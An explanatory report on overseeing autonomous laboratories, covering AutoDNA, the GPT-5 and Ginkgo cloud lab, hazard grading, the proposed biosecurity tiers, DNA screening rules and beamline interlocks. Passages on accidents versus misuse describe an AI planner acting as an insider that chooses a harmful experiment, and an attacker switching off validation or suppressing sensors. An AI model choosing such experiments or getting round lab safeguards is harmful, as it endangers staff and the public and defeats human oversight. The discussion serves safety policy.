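# Oversight of autonomous scientific laboratories in proportion to hazard and to the significance of their claims

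## What an autonomous laboratory is and who answers for it

In an autonomous laboratory, or self-driving laboratory, software selects experiments, machines carry them out, and the results guide the next selection. Researchers have built such laboratories in chemistry, materials science and biology. Tobias and Wahab (2025), in *Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories*, trace the idea to a 1982 machine that adjusted its own solvent mixture to separate organic compounds, and to a 1988 robot arm that varied quantities and reaction times to improve a chemical reaction. The main change since then has been in the software. In the newest laboratories, experiments are selected by agents, which are AI systems that plan steps and call tools or instruments to reach a goal that people have set.

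Laboratories need oversight because an experiment can hurt someone and a wrong result can mislead everyone who relies on it. Existing forms of oversight, from biosafety committees to journal referees, developed around scientists who choose their own experiments and can explain their choices. An autonomous laboratory can run thousands of experiments without a person choosing each one.

### The closed loop

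Engineers use the term "closed loop" for the cycle of choosing an experiment, running it, measuring the result and using that result to choose the next experiment. A campaign is a series of such experiments toward one objective, within an approved scope and budget. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe a small campaign at AutoDNA, their laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, in *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering*.

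A user asked for a way to make DNA with an enzyme at the highest yield and in the shortest time, and said yield mattered more. In each cycle of this method, the enzyme adds one DNA letter to the end of each growing strand. The letter carries a chemical block that prevents another from attaching until a second reaction removes the block. The main goal was to improve the stepwise yield, which is the share of strands that gain the right letter in each cycle. Small losses compound, so if the stepwise yield is *y*, the share of complete strands after *n* cycles is *y*ⁿ. After eight cycles, a stepwise yield of 93% leaves about 56% of strands complete, and 98% leaves about 85%.

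One agent searched the literature, another drafted procedures, and a third checked them against the reagents in stock. They produced two candidate procedures with different solutions for washing the strands. A fourth agent translated the procedures into control code for pipettes, robot arms and heaters, and a fifth scheduled the runs and checked the results. The two washes gave yields of 93.0% and 94.0%, and the planning agent kept the better one. A sixth agent, which proposes reasons for poor results, then suggested a detergent, which raised the yield to 94.2%. More cobalt chloride, which helps the enzyme work, raised it to 96.2%, and more of both the enzyme and the blocked letters raised it to 98.0%. The planning agent then shortened the reaction, which was the user's other goal. The yield fell to 97.8%, and the agent ended the campaign. A human chemist might have tried a smaller reduction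 in reaction time before stopping.

Wu and colleagues then tested the method on an eight-letter strand and measured an average stepwise yield of 97.7%, about what chemists had already reached by hand. Most of the remaining errors were missing letters, which the team attributed to clumping of the magnetic beads that hold the strands. People had chosen the goal, the order of priorities, the instruments and the stock of reagents, while the software determined which variables to change, in what order, and when to stop.

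### Automation and autonomy

A laboratory can be full of robots without being autonomous, because fixed automation follows a sequence that people wrote in advance. Drug companies have long used robots to test large libraries of compounds, and these robots move on to the next compound regardless of the last result. The review *Automated Biomedical Research Laboratories* identifies Adam, a "robot scientist" whose design was published in 2004 and results in 2009, as the step from automated execution to automated reasoning. Adam generated hypotheses about the genes behind yeast metabolism and tested them, and researchers later confirmed its conclusions by hand. Its successor, Eve, used statistics to pick out promising drug compounds instead of screening every one.

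Tobias and Wahab set out a ladder of five levels, which other researchers had adapted from the levels for self-driving cars:

- Level 1, assisted operation: a machine helps with defined tasks, such as dispensing liquids.
- Level 2, partial autonomy: software takes over at least one intellectual task, such as drafting a protocol.
- Level 3, conditional autonomy: the system runs whole cycles and learns from each, and people step in only for anomalies. Most self-driving laboratories stood here in 2025.
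- Level 4, high autonomy: people supply the first hypotheses and goals, and the system revises the hypotheses as results come in. Adam and Eve belong here.
- Level 5, full autonomy: people set a broad research goal, then restock and maintain the machines. Tobias and Wahab knew of no example.

Other scales of autonomy exist, including one for large shared facilities. Tobias and Wahab themselves prefer a scheme that grades hardware and software separately. The software grade depends on who sets the search space (the variables and their ranges of values) and who selects the experiments within it. Grading the two separately is useful for oversight because hardware autonomy determines how often a person is near the experiment, while software autonomy determines how much of the experiment a person has thought about beforehand.

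### Two laboratories of 2026

In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks published what may be the largest, and is at least the best-known, demonstration so far in biology of what is called an autonomous laboratory. They connected OpenAI's language model GPT-5 to Ginkgo's cloud laboratory in Boston, an automated laboratory where outside customers submit experiments remotely. The aim was to lower the cost per gram of one fluorescent test protein made by cell-free protein synthesis, which uses a mixture of cell contents instead of living cells.

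Smith, Wong and colleagues describe the procedure in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*. GPT-5 designed plates of 384 small wells, each plate holding 78 recipes in four copies, plus controls. A validation program rejected designs that broke the plate layout, used reagents not in the inventory or exceeded the permitted volumes. Robots mixed and incubated the recipes from the remaining designs and measured their fluorescence, and the protein yields went back to GPT-5 for the next round.

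The first of the six rounds started with no data. Results varied widely between copies of the same recipe. GPT-5 noted this in its notebook entries, and the team reformulated several stock solutions to reduce the variation. After the second round, the team bought many of the reagents that GPT-5 had proposed. Before the fourth round, Ginkgo's staff improved the DNA template and the cell extract, and the team gave GPT-5 internet access, data analysis tools, fuller experimental records and the preprint that described the previous best result. Performance then jumped, but because all of these changes were made together, the experiment cannot show how much of the jump came from the model.

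The best recipe produced the protein at $422 per gram, 40% less than the earlier benchmark of $698. These figures come from a follow-up test in small tubes, which Smith and colleagues describe as manual. In the robots' 384-well plates, the same recipe made about a tenth as much protein per litre. Michael Jewett, whose laboratory at Stanford had set the benchmark, called the work "a pretty big deal" in Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*. It is less clear how well the result carries over to other proteins. Smith and colleagues tried one of the top recipes on twelve more and could detect nine, six of them in large enough amounts to see on a standard gel.

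Published counts of the experiments differ. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) attributes more than 36,000 recipes on 580 plates to the six rounds. Smith and colleagues give that as the total for the whole project and assign 29,527 recipes on 480 plates to the six rounds, although their round-by-round figures add up to 28,008. The difference hardly matters for the price of a protein, but it shows how quickly a simple count becomes hard to check when experiments run at this pace.

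People did much of the work in this laboratory. Ginkgo's staff wrote every robot protocol and prepared, loaded and unloaded the reagents. The team deliberately kept GPT-5 away from writing protocols and confined it to recipes within a fixed operating envelope (stated limits on materials, quantities and other conditions). Two faulty plates out of 480 still passed validation and ran. In one, GPT-5 had changed the amount of a required buffer to make room for other ingredients, and the wells received too much liquid. The team then added a check for this error. In the other, a unit conversion error left only two sugars in the wells. Both mistakes were harmless, probably because of the short list of reagents more than the validation program, since the constraints that Smith and colleagues list concern whether a plate is well formed and can run.

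AutoDNA, published in *Nature* on 4 November 2026, gives its software more of the work. IT之家's *上海交大构建 AI 原生科学实验室 AutoDNA 装置* contrasts it with earlier laboratories in which experts configured the instruments, prescribed the workflow and set the rules for optimisation. In AutoDNA, agents read the instrument manuals and write the control code. The main demonstration stored digital data in DNA and read it back. In the 2025 version, the system wrote a one-sentence quotation from Stephen Hawking into 78 short strands and recovered it without error after 162.9 hours and 9,365 machine steps on 25 instruments. 中村's *AIは、実験室でどこまで働けるか* (2026) reports 11,382 instrument operations for the published run, again with no error in the recovered data.

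People restocked AutoDNA's reagents and consumables and maintained its machines, and 中村 points out that it ran specific experiments on equipment prepared for those experiments. But nobody had to write the code for each experiment. In a nucleic acid test, the coding agent at first left out the step that moves the reagents, so the heater and the fluorescence reader would have worked on empty wells. It then found and fixed the omission. At Ginkgo, a similar omission would have been an error in a protocol that an employee wrote.

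AutoDNA's creators say it comes close to level 5 on the scheme that grades hardware and software, because its agents construct the search space as well as select the experiments. But the DNA synthesis campaign improved a known method toward a known standard. In their July 2026 roadmap, *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science*, Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues found no verified case of an agent that had made a genuinely novel discovery and confirmed it by experiment from end to end. Both laboratories show that software can run a long campaign, but not whether it can be trusted with a new kind of question.

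### Hazard, risk and proportion

A hazard is a source of possible harm, regardless of how likely the harm is. The cobalt chloride in AutoDNA's campaign is a hazard whether it is in a sealed bottle or an open dish, because it is harmful if swallowed and may cause cancer if inhaled. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, so the open dish poses a much greater risk than the sealed bottle. Robots often change the risk without changing the hazard. They reduce it by keeping people away from the dish, but they can also increase it by repeating one mistake across hundreds of wells before anyone checks.

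Proportionate oversight is oversight whose amount rises with what could go wrong. Nuclear and accelerator regulators call this a graded approach. The most exact official statement is a rule in force, section 830.3 of Title 10 of the US Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 830.3), which belongs to the safety rules for the Department of Energy's nuclear facilities. It defines the graded approach as a process for ensuring that the level of analysis, documentation and action used to comply with a requirement is commensurate with:

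- the relative importance to safety, safeguards and security;
- the magnitude of any hazard involved;
- the stage of the facility's life cycle;
- the facility's programmatic mission;
- the facility's particular characteristics;
- the relative importance of radiological and nonradiological hazards;
- any other relevant factor.

Under this definition, the requirement still applies, but the effort needed to meet it varies. A small store of radioactive sources and a reactor may both need a hazard analysis, but the store's can be much shorter.

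The rule does not apply to a protein laboratory in Boston, and its list does not include the importance of a scientific finding. That importance, called "claim significance" here, is how much a claimed result would change what people believe or do if they accepted it. It differs from statistical significance, which can be high even for a trivial finding. A better washing solution for DNA synthesis matters to a few specialists. The A-Lab paper of 2023 claimed dozens of new materials made in a matter of days, a result that concerns a whole field. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* recounts the paper's later correction.

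### The bodies that oversee an ordinary laboratory

Names and powers differ between countries, but a laboratory in a university or company commonly deals with six kinds of overseer:

- The safety office trains staff, inspects rooms and keeps watch over dangerous chemicals and equipment.
- The biosafety committee reviews work with pathogens and engineered genetic material and decides what containment it needs.
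- The ethics board reviews research on people, including much work with their samples and identifiable data.
- The facility, where scientists use shared instruments or a cloud laboratory, decides what may enter and what may run.
- The journal sends a paper to referees, who judge whether the evidence supports the claim, and its editors can later correct or retract it.
- The regulator enforces the law through inspections, penalties and, where the work needs a licence, the power to withdraw it.

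Of the six, only the journal is mainly concerned with whether a claim is true, and it usually sees the work after the experiments have ended. A company can also announce a result without a journal. OpenAI and Ginkgo released their paper themselves, and it had not been peer reviewed by June 2026, according to *Scientists in 'autonomous laboratories' are starting to outsource work to robots*, an NPR report that the local station WKNO republished.

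All six deal with people and institutions, who can sign an application, lose a licence or appear in court. Tobias and Wahab think the safety and security problems of autonomous laboratories can be overcome if, among other things, a human remains ultimately accountable. In a cloud laboratory, it is not obvious who that should be. The customer set the goal, the developer supplied the model that chose the experiment, and the operator owns the robots that carried it out. Ginkgo's founders told NPR that people must still provide the right questions and constraints, which makes whoever writes them partly responsible.

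Which oversight requirements (reporting, auditing, human supervision and replication) should grow with the harm an autonomous laboratory could do, and which with the significance of what it claims to have found?

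## Hazardous materials: what a laboratory holds and what it could make

Oversight that rises with hazard requires a way to grade laboratories. US rules mostly grade them by the type, quantity and danger of the materials they hold. A proposal published in July 2026 would also grade biological laboratories by capability, meaning what an attacker who took over the equipment could make with it. The same laboratory can rate as low hazard by one method and high hazard by the other.

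### Chemicals

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has had a standard for chemical work in laboratories since 1990 (29 CFR 1910.1450). The standard leaves most of the detail to the employer, who must write a chemical hygiene plan, appoint an officer to run it, train the staff and review the plan every year. The plan must include extra protection for work with carcinogens, reproductive toxins and acutely poisonous substances, and state which operations need prior approval.

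The standard covers only work at laboratory scale, meaning work with containers that one person can handle easily and safely. OSHA has a separate process safety rule for large quantities (29 CFR 1910.119), aimed at chemical plants. It lists more than 130 highly hazardous chemicals and sets a threshold for each, such as 1,500 pounds (680 kg) for chlorine and 10,000 pounds (4.5 tonnes) for anhydrous ammonia. An employer with that much in one process must analyse the hazards, keep written operating procedures, maintain the equipment and check its own compliance every three years. It must also review changes to the chemicals, equipment or procedures before making them, except like-for-like replacements.

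The Environmental Protection Agency has a parallel rule that protects the public around a site (40 CFR Part 68), with its own thresholds. Chemicals in a laboratory do not count towards those thresholds if a technically qualified person supervises the work. The people who drafted that exemption had no reason to consider whether a chemist counts as supervising while off site and not monitoring the robots.

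Few research laboratories come near any of these thresholds, so in practice the main control on a chemistry laboratory is the plan its own institution wrote.

### Microbes and toxins

Biologists use three classifications that are easy to confuse. Risk groups classify the organism. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) puts organisms that do not cause disease in healthy adults in risk group 1, and those that cause serious or lethal disease, usually with no vaccine or treatment, in risk group 4, which includes Ebola virus. Biosafety levels classify the room and the working practices, from an ordinary bench at level 1 to full-body suits or sealed cabinets at level 4. The level often matches the risk group, but a procedure that produces fine droplets can require a higher level. The select agent rules cover a list of pathogens and toxins that the government considers a severe threat to people,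 animals or plants. A laboratory must register before it holds anything on the list, and the government vets the people who will have access. The rules exempt small amounts of the listed toxins.

*Automated Laboratory Security Tiers* (Smith, Hanke and colleagues, 2026) describes US biosafety oversight as a patchwork. (Matthew Smith of Johns Hopkins University is not the first author of the Ginkgo paper.) Of the three classifications, only the select agent list is law for everyone. The NIH guidelines, which contain the risk groups, bind institutions that take NIH money for genetic engineering research, and the biosafety levels come from an advisory manual.

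In July 2026 the White House added a policy on high-risk life sciences research. According to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), the NIH director, Jay Bhattacharya, described three principles behind it: some categories of research are too risky to pursue, all of biomedical research must assess and monitor its risks, and researchers, institutions and funders will be accountable for evaluating and reporting high-risk work. Like the older rules, the policy depends on someone knowing what the laboratory is working on.

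### What an autonomous planner changes

An autonomous planner can propose many combinations of reagents that nobody has assessed, whereas a chemist who mixes two reagents for the first time usually has some idea of what will happen or can look it up. Even ordinary reagents can be dangerous together. Bleach and acid, for example, release chlorine when mixed. Forty reagents make 780 possible pairs and 9,880 possible groups of three, even before anyone varies the concentration, order of mixing or temperature. A safety officer could check 780 pairs against a compatibility chart, but could not check the Ginkgo project's 36,000 recipes one at a time.

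OSHA's requirement of prior approval leaves the employer to decide what counts as an operation. If every new recipe is an operation, the laboratory has to stop after each cycle and wait for approval, but if the whole campaign is one operation, a single approval covers mixtures that no one has considered. The standard also requires the employer to assume that a by-product of unknown composition is hazardous. Unknown products turn up occasionally in most laboratories, but they may make up most of the output of a self-driving laboratory that searches for new materials.

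Assessing the operating envelope seems more workable than assessing the recipes. A reviewer looks for the worst mixture that the limits allow, and approves the envelope only if that mixture would be tolerable. But envelopes change: the Ginkgo team bought new reagents partway through, and each purchase could in principle have changed the worst mixture. The process safety rule addresses this problem by requiring review of every change before it happens, though it applies to plants with tonnes of chlorine, not to a room with forty bottles. A laboratory could adopt the same requirement voluntarily in its chemical hygiene plan.

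Small quantities also add up over repeated experiments. The Ginkgo project used 580 plates with 384 wells each, or 222,720 wells. If each well held 50 microlitres, an illustrative figure, the total would be about 11 litres. Every plate would pass OSHA's test of a container that one person can handle, and the total would be far below any process safety threshold. Someone would still have to store and dispose of all that liquid, and if it were toxic or flammable, a limit on each experiment would not have revealed the accumulated hazard. An envelope therefore needs a limit for the whole campaign, including the waste, as well as one for each run.

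A reaction that has run safely thousands of times in a small well may still overheat when the software scales it up. In a vessel ten times as wide, deep and long, the mixture has a thousand times the volume and gives off a thousand times the heat. The surface through which the heat escapes is only a hundred times larger, so each square centimetre has to shed ten times as much. The equipment therefore needs a way to stop the reaction safely if it overheats.

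*Automated Biomedical Research Laboratories* lists clogs, precipitates and contamination among the physical problems that experienced technicians handle routinely and autonomous platforms often do not. A clog is a nuisance in a tube of buffer solution, but it can injure the next person who opens the machine if the tube holds a corrosive liquid under pressure.

Grading by materials is still useful, because a chemical's properties do not depend on who chose the experiment. But an inventory made at the start of a campaign becomes less informative as the software chooses new experiments, so somebody has to keep it up to date.

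### Grading by latent capability

Smith and colleagues focus instead on latent capability, which they define as what a laboratory could produce if it were compromised, as opposed to what it currently handles. A laboratory that works only with harmless organisms might own instruments that someone could misuse to make something more dangerous. The NIH guidelines, the biosafety manual and the select agent rules do little to address this risk because they all concern agents that a laboratory knowingly handles. A facility with advanced equipment but no regulated material on site can fall entirely outside them.

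The proposed Automated Laboratory Security Tiers (AST) would sort automated biological laboratories by the worst thing they could produce if "fully compromised", meaning that an attacker controls the experiments and computer systems well enough to get past every safeguard. Under this deliberately severe assumption, a laboratory would get no credit for a validation program like Ginkgo's, because the attacker is assumed to have switched it off.

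There are three tiers:

- AST-0 is for laboratories with no equipment to make, modify or grow organisms, viruses or nucleic acids (DNA and RNA).
- AST-1 is for laboratories that have such equipment but that no assessment has placed in AST-2. It includes laboratories that could make only risk group 1 organisms, and also those that nobody has assessed.
- AST-2 is for laboratories that could produce a pathogen from risk groups 2 to 4 or the select agent list, or that could carry out automated engineering of proteins relevant to pathogens. Toxins that are not infectious do not count.

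AST-2 divides into Low and High according to how the laboratory operates. Smith and colleagues name four factors that push a laboratory towards High: accepting biological samples from customers, shipping biological material out, being able to produce at large scale, and being able to make a pathogen easily, which would leave defenders less time to react. They leave industry and regulators to decide how much weight each factor should have.

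The safeguards accumulate, so each tier keeps everything below it. AST-0 adds nothing to standard practice.

| Area | AST-1 | AST-2 Low adds | AST-2 High adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | Basic identity check, such as an institutional email address | Watchlist and government checks, with a rigorous know-your-customer process | Alerts shared between laboratories, checks on who owns the customer, payment tracing |
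| Orders and experiments | Screening of DNA and RNA sequences that customers order | Screening of experimental protocols, more advanced sequence screening, sequencing of incoming material | Sequencing of outgoing material |
| Computers and equipment | Inventory, patching, no default passwords, stronger administrator logins, no public access points | Strict authentication and network access controls | Isolation of laboratory systems from the internet, protection designed for laboratory equipment, regular drills |
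| Staff | Nothing further | Background checks, cooperation with law enforcement | Two people for critical tasks, continuous reliability monitoring |
| Independent checks | Nothing further | Third-party audits and simulated attacks | Full-scale exercises with a regulator watching |

AutoDNA in Shanghai, for example, makes DNA, so it could not be in AST-0, even though the Stephen Hawking quotation it stored is harmless. Whether it would stay in AST-1 depends on an assessment of everything else the equipment could do. The tier applies to the facility, not to each campaign, so even an experiment with no living organisms would run under the facility's tier.

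One requirement in the table may be hard for a cloud laboratory to meet. AST-2 High calls for isolating laboratory information systems from the internet, but the laboratory's customers work over the internet. A controlled gateway might satisfy both the requirement and the customers, though it would cost money and slow the work. Smith and colleagues accept that their controls need field trials to see whether they are feasible.

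### The evidence behind the tiers

The framework is based on a review of public documents and on 19 interviews with 21 people between September and December 2025. Nine were experts in biosecurity and related subjects, seven worked in the biotechnology industry, and five operated automated laboratories or did science in them. The team approached the first interviewees directly and found many of the later ones through introductions. That is a reasonable way to reach a small and guarded sector, but people tend to introduce others who think as they do, and five people from the laboratories is a small sample for describing how they run.

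Most of the laboratory operators and biosecurity experts did not believe current automated laboratories could produce pathogens without extensive effort by workers on site. Commercial laboratories mainly run standard, repeatable procedures for drug and biotechnology companies. Setting up a complex new protocol still takes a lot of human work and practical knowledge, and staff would probably notice an unusual experiment. Smith and colleagues conclude that most current laboratories lack the latent capacity for serious harm, and they describe actual capabilities at the end of 2025 as "likely very limited".

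They also say that nobody has formally tested this. The whole framework depends on capability, and the evidence about capability is expert opinion plus whatever companies choose to publish. The opinion is probably right for the laboratories they reviewed, but it doesn't cover other laboratories or those that will open in the next few years. They argue for acting now on the grounds that security is much easier to build in than to add later, which is plausible, though people can say it of almost any technology.

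The tiers are also untested in that no laboratory has yet shown that their boundaries separate greater risks from smaller ones. AST-2 combines risk groups 2, 3 and 4 because the team could not find levels of laboratory capability that match the severity of the pathogen. This weakens the claim that the tiers are proportionate to hazard, since a laboratory that could make only a mild pathogen would be in the same tier as one that could make a lethal one. And because unassessed laboratories go into AST-1, an operator who suspects that an assessment would go badly has a reason to delay it.

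A more basic limit is that the tiers apply to one laboratory at a time. Several laboratories could each do a harmless-looking part of a harmful project, and all of them might be in AST-1. Smith and colleagues say their framework does not fully address this. They think laboratories would need to share data and coordinate their screening, and would need help from national authorities because voluntary cooperation alone could not sustain the effort. RAND researchers had already proposed a security consortium for cloud laboratories in 2024, modeled on the one DNA suppliers formed.

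Experts told the team that the intermediate steps of dangerous work look much like ordinary laboratory work, whereas many dangerous DNA sequences are distinctive. A laboratory therefore cannot rely on protocol screening alone, so the framework applies safeguards to customers, orders, computers and staff.

Smith and colleagues also argue that automation could help oversight. If capability moves from many small manual laboratories into a few large automated ones, regulators have fewer places to watch and can hold them all to one standard. This holds only if the large laboratories are actually monitored, and Smith and colleagues propose to begin with voluntary self-assessment, then add outside verification for AST-2, and keep compulsory rules in reserve.

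### Why accidents and misuse need different controls

Accident prevention assumes that failures are unintended and, with good design, mostly independent of each other. Suppose two sensors each miss an overheating vessel one time in a hundred. If they fail independently, both miss it one time in ten thousand. But an attacker who controls the software that reads both sensors can suppress both warnings at once. The second sensor then adds no protection, so the estimate for accidents does not apply to sabotage.

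Checks on customers and staff have the opposite weakness, because they miss accidents. Smith and colleagues describe how an automated laboratory might make a dangerous quantity of a toxin by mistake. Toxins have legitimate uses (botulinum toxin is a pharmaceutical product), and a unit conversion error in a protocol could multiply the amount beyond what the safety equipment can handle. In this case the customer is genuine, the order is lawful and the sequence has passed its screening, so every misuse control in the table has worked. A fixed cap on quantity would catch the error. Ginkgo's own unit conversion error was harmless, but it did not involve a toxin.

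Safety and security controls can also conflict, so a laboratory that puts one committee in charge of both should expect some disagreements. A notice on the door listing the chemicals inside helps firefighters, but it would also help a thief. Safety officers want staff to report near misses widely so that others can learn from them, while security officers want to keep weaknesses quiet until someone has fixed them.

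A few measures protect against both accidents and attacks. A hardware interlock blocks a dangerous action whether the command came from a bug or an intruder. Smith and colleagues want research on logs that the control software cannot overwrite, which would help investigators after either kind of event. Experienced people on site may be the most important shared safeguard at present, but automation removes them.

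An AI planner is neither clearly an outsider nor clearly an insider. Smith and colleagues wrote about human attackers, but say their controls would work equally well against an AI system because the controls block the routes of access. That seems right for an AI system outside the laboratory, but the operator has already given the laboratory's own planner access. If the planner chose a harmful experiment, whether because its goal was poorly stated or because someone had tampered with its instructions, it would be closer to an insider. Two-person approval of critical tasks would still work against it, though a background check would be of little use.

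### The 2026 rules on ordering synthetic DNA

Much biological work starts with DNA that a laboratory buys from a supplier, so the order is a natural place for a check. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces screening by suppliers to the mid-2000s, when private companies developed software for voluntary use. The supplier compares the order with sequences from known pathogens and toxins. If something matches, it investigates the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack, who heads a supplier, calls this system useful and "largely an honor system". Screening costs money and delays orders, so a company that skips it may win the sale.

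In April 2024 the US government made DNA synthesis screening a condition of federal life sciences funding. According to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, funded researchers were to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, only from suppliers that followed the framework. Suppliers largely attested to their own compliance. An executive order in May 2025 directed agencies to revise or replace the framework.

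The replacement came on 5 November 2026, fifteen months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* gives the main terms (NTI is the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit group that also works on biological threats). Anyone who receives federal life sciences funding, directly or through another recipient, must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified "Adherent Suppliers". These suppliers must:

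- send every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of DNA or RNA) through a screener that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified;
- verify who the customer is;
- report flagged orders to the federal authorities;
- keep records for at least eight years.

The same purchasing rule applies to benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA in the laboratory. A new machine must block any job that a verified screener has not authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions NIST has checked. NIST will also write the standards and test screeners and suppliers with simulated attacks. The Department of Health and Human Services will publish a list of approved suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years,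 and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

The policy comes into force in stages over 340 days and takes full effect in October 2027. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, collects reactions from specialists. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get the money for so much work in so short a time. Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomed the policy and expected it to create a lot of work for biosafety officers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that it applies only to new machines, while laboratories already have many older ones. The government encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy back the older machines or offer trade-ins.

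These rules apply according to a laboratory's funding and equipment, whether or not it is automated. A university that runs an autonomous laboratory on federal life sciences money must buy from approved suppliers. If it buys a new synthesizer, each job needs authorisation, whether a student or an AI agent submitted it. This is a good feature because the check is built into the machine and does not depend on anyone reading the agent's plans.

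A private company that runs an autonomous laboratory on its own money has no such duty. NTI notes that the policy expresses a hope that screening will spread to all orders but has no means of enforcing this. Coverage is less clear for cloud laboratories. A federally funded researcher might send an experiment to a private one, and under ordinary federal grant rules a firm that sells the same service to many customers is usually a contractor, not a recipient of the grant. The rule would then seem not to cover the cloud laboratory's own purchases, unless the laboratory supplies synthetic DNA to the researcher and so has to qualify as a supplier. This is one reading of the policy's scope, and an official interpretation could differ. Even where the rules apply, they deal with DNA orders and synthesizers and do not require the checks on protocols, customers' samples and control systems that AST-2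 would add.

Several bills before Congress would go further. Senator Tom Cotton's S. 3741, introduced in January 2026, would direct the Secretary of Commerce to make gene synthesis providers screen their orders and customers, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). NTI wants Congress to merge the bill with a House bill and cover every supplier that sells in the United States, whoever the buyer is. Legal 500's *Bipartisan, Bicameral Bills Would Designate Biotechnology And Biomanufacturing As Critical Infrastructure* (2026) describes two further pairs of bills that would have the federal government protect biotechnology facilities and genetic data as critical infrastructure. These come closer to the AST framework's concern with computer security, though they begin with work plans and training rather than duties on laboratories.

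Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, points to parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand. She suggests that suppliers outside the United States may adopt US screening just to keep selling to American customers. That would help with purchased DNA, but it would do little about a laboratory like AutoDNA, which makes its own.

### A harmless store in a well-equipped building

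A private contract laboratory in the United States might stock salts, sugars, buffers and a harmless laboratory strain of bacteria. It might also have instruments for making DNA, growing cells and testing large numbers of proteins, all controlled by one software system. Customers would send samples and receive products by courier.

Oversight graded by materials requires little of this laboratory. It needs a short chemical hygiene plan. Its chemical quantities are far below every process safety threshold, its organisms are in risk group 1, biosafety level 1 is enough, and it has no select agents to register. Because it receives no federal money, it can also buy DNA from any supplier. An inspector would find everything in order, and this level of oversight would be about right for preventing accidents.

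Under grading by capability, the laboratory starts in AST-1 because nobody has assessed it. If an assessment found that its equipment could produce a pathogen, it would move to AST-2, even if the materials it holds had not changed. Because it accepts samples and ships products, it might well be placed in AST-2 High, with background checks for staff, sequencing of incoming samples and outgoing products, and regulators attending its exercises. On present evidence, most laboratories like this would not reach AST-2, but finding out whether one does would take a test that no US rule now requires.

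The opposite case is a self-driving chemistry laboratory with toxic gases, flammable solvents and no biological equipment. Grading by materials would rightly require it to take great care over ventilation, storage and limits on what the software may mix. The AST framework would place it in AST-0, which requires nothing beyond standard practice. It would be a mistake to take AST-0 to mean safe, since the framework covers only biological misuse and an attacker could do plenty of harm with toxic gas. No equally detailed proposal yet exists for chemistry.

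A laboratory needs both grades and should not average them. The materials it holds should determine its accident controls, which should be reviewed whenever the software's list of reagents or scale of work changes. Its equipment should determine its security controls, starting with an assessment of what that equipment can do. For most autonomous laboratories in 2026, accident controls are more urgent, because these laboratories already handle chemicals every day and, as far as anyone knows, cannot yet make a pathogen unaided.

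## Beamlines and other large shared facilities

The staff of a contract laboratory know what is on their shelves and own the machines around them. At a large shared facility, this knowledge is split between the facility, which owns the instrument, and visiting scientists, who bring the samples, often for only a few days.

Many of these facilities are synchrotrons, which keep electrons circulating in a ring at almost the speed of light. The electrons give off intense X-rays when magnets bend their path. A beamline is the set of pipes, mirrors, shutters and detectors that carries those X-rays to an experiment. It ends in a hutch, a shielded room that holds the sample. People must leave the hutch before the beam comes on.

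A beamline has three kinds of hazard:

- Radiation: the X-ray beam can cause a serious burn within seconds, and the electron beam produces more radiation wherever it strikes something.
- Samples and equipment from outside: visitors bring toxic, flammable, radioactive or infectious samples, along with furnaces and pressure cells that the staff may never have seen.
- Damage to a scarce instrument: a motor that drives a sample holder into a detector hurts nobody in an empty hutch, but it can ruin the visit of a group that waited months for its turn, and the next group's visit too.

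### Safety limits for the accelerator

The US rule in force is Order 420.2E, the U.S. Department of Energy's *Safety of Accelerators* (2026). The department approved it on 5 August 2026 to replace the 2022 version, 420.2D. Contracts make the Order binding on the contractors that run the department's accelerators, so a contractor whose contract still cites 420.2D follows that version until the contract changes.

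Before it runs a beam, a contractor must have:

- a safety assessment document, which analyses the hazards in a depth set by the graded approach;
- an accelerator safety envelope, which sets the limits for safe operation and needs the department's approval;
- a process for reviewing new hazards, which the Order calls unreviewed safety issues;
- an independent review of whether the equipment, staff and procedures are ready.

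The safety envelope includes "credited controls", such as interlocks and physical barriers, which a safety analysis has found essential for protecting workers, the public and the environment. It can also include staffing rules. Jefferson Lab's *CEBAF-LERF Accelerator Safety Envelope* (2025) sets them for running the beam, with separate entries depending on how far along the machine the beam travels. Replacing those operators with software would mean changing the envelope, which the department would have to approve.

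If an activity goes outside the envelope, the contractor must stop it immediately and put the equipment in a safe and stable configuration. If the department orders a shutdown, it must also approve the restart.

The Order does not mention AI, but its definition of accelerator operations covers an agent's work at a beamline because it includes experiments that use the beam and the installation of samples. Connecting an agent that can only move a sample within existing limits would probably not raise an unreviewed safety issue. Giving an agent control of the magnets that steer the electrons might raise one. If the envelope did not adequately cover the new hazard, the department would have to approve the work before it began.

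Small machines such as electron microscopes and laboratory X-ray generators are exempt from most of these requirements. At the other extreme, a more senior official must approve the envelope if a credible accident could expose someone at the site boundary to more than 1 rem (0.01 sieverts) even with the controls working. That dose is about equal to three years of natural background radiation in the United States.

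### Interlocks that keep people out of the beam

The interlocks on a hutch protect people from the X-rays. Typically, someone searches the hutch before the beam comes on, pressing buttons along a route that forces them to look everywhere, and the shutter can open only after they have left and closed the door. If anyone opens the door, the shutter closes or the whole ring loses its beam. Engineers normally duplicate the switches and wire them to dedicated controllers that the experiment's computers cannot override, so an agent running the experiment cannot open the shutter while the door is open.

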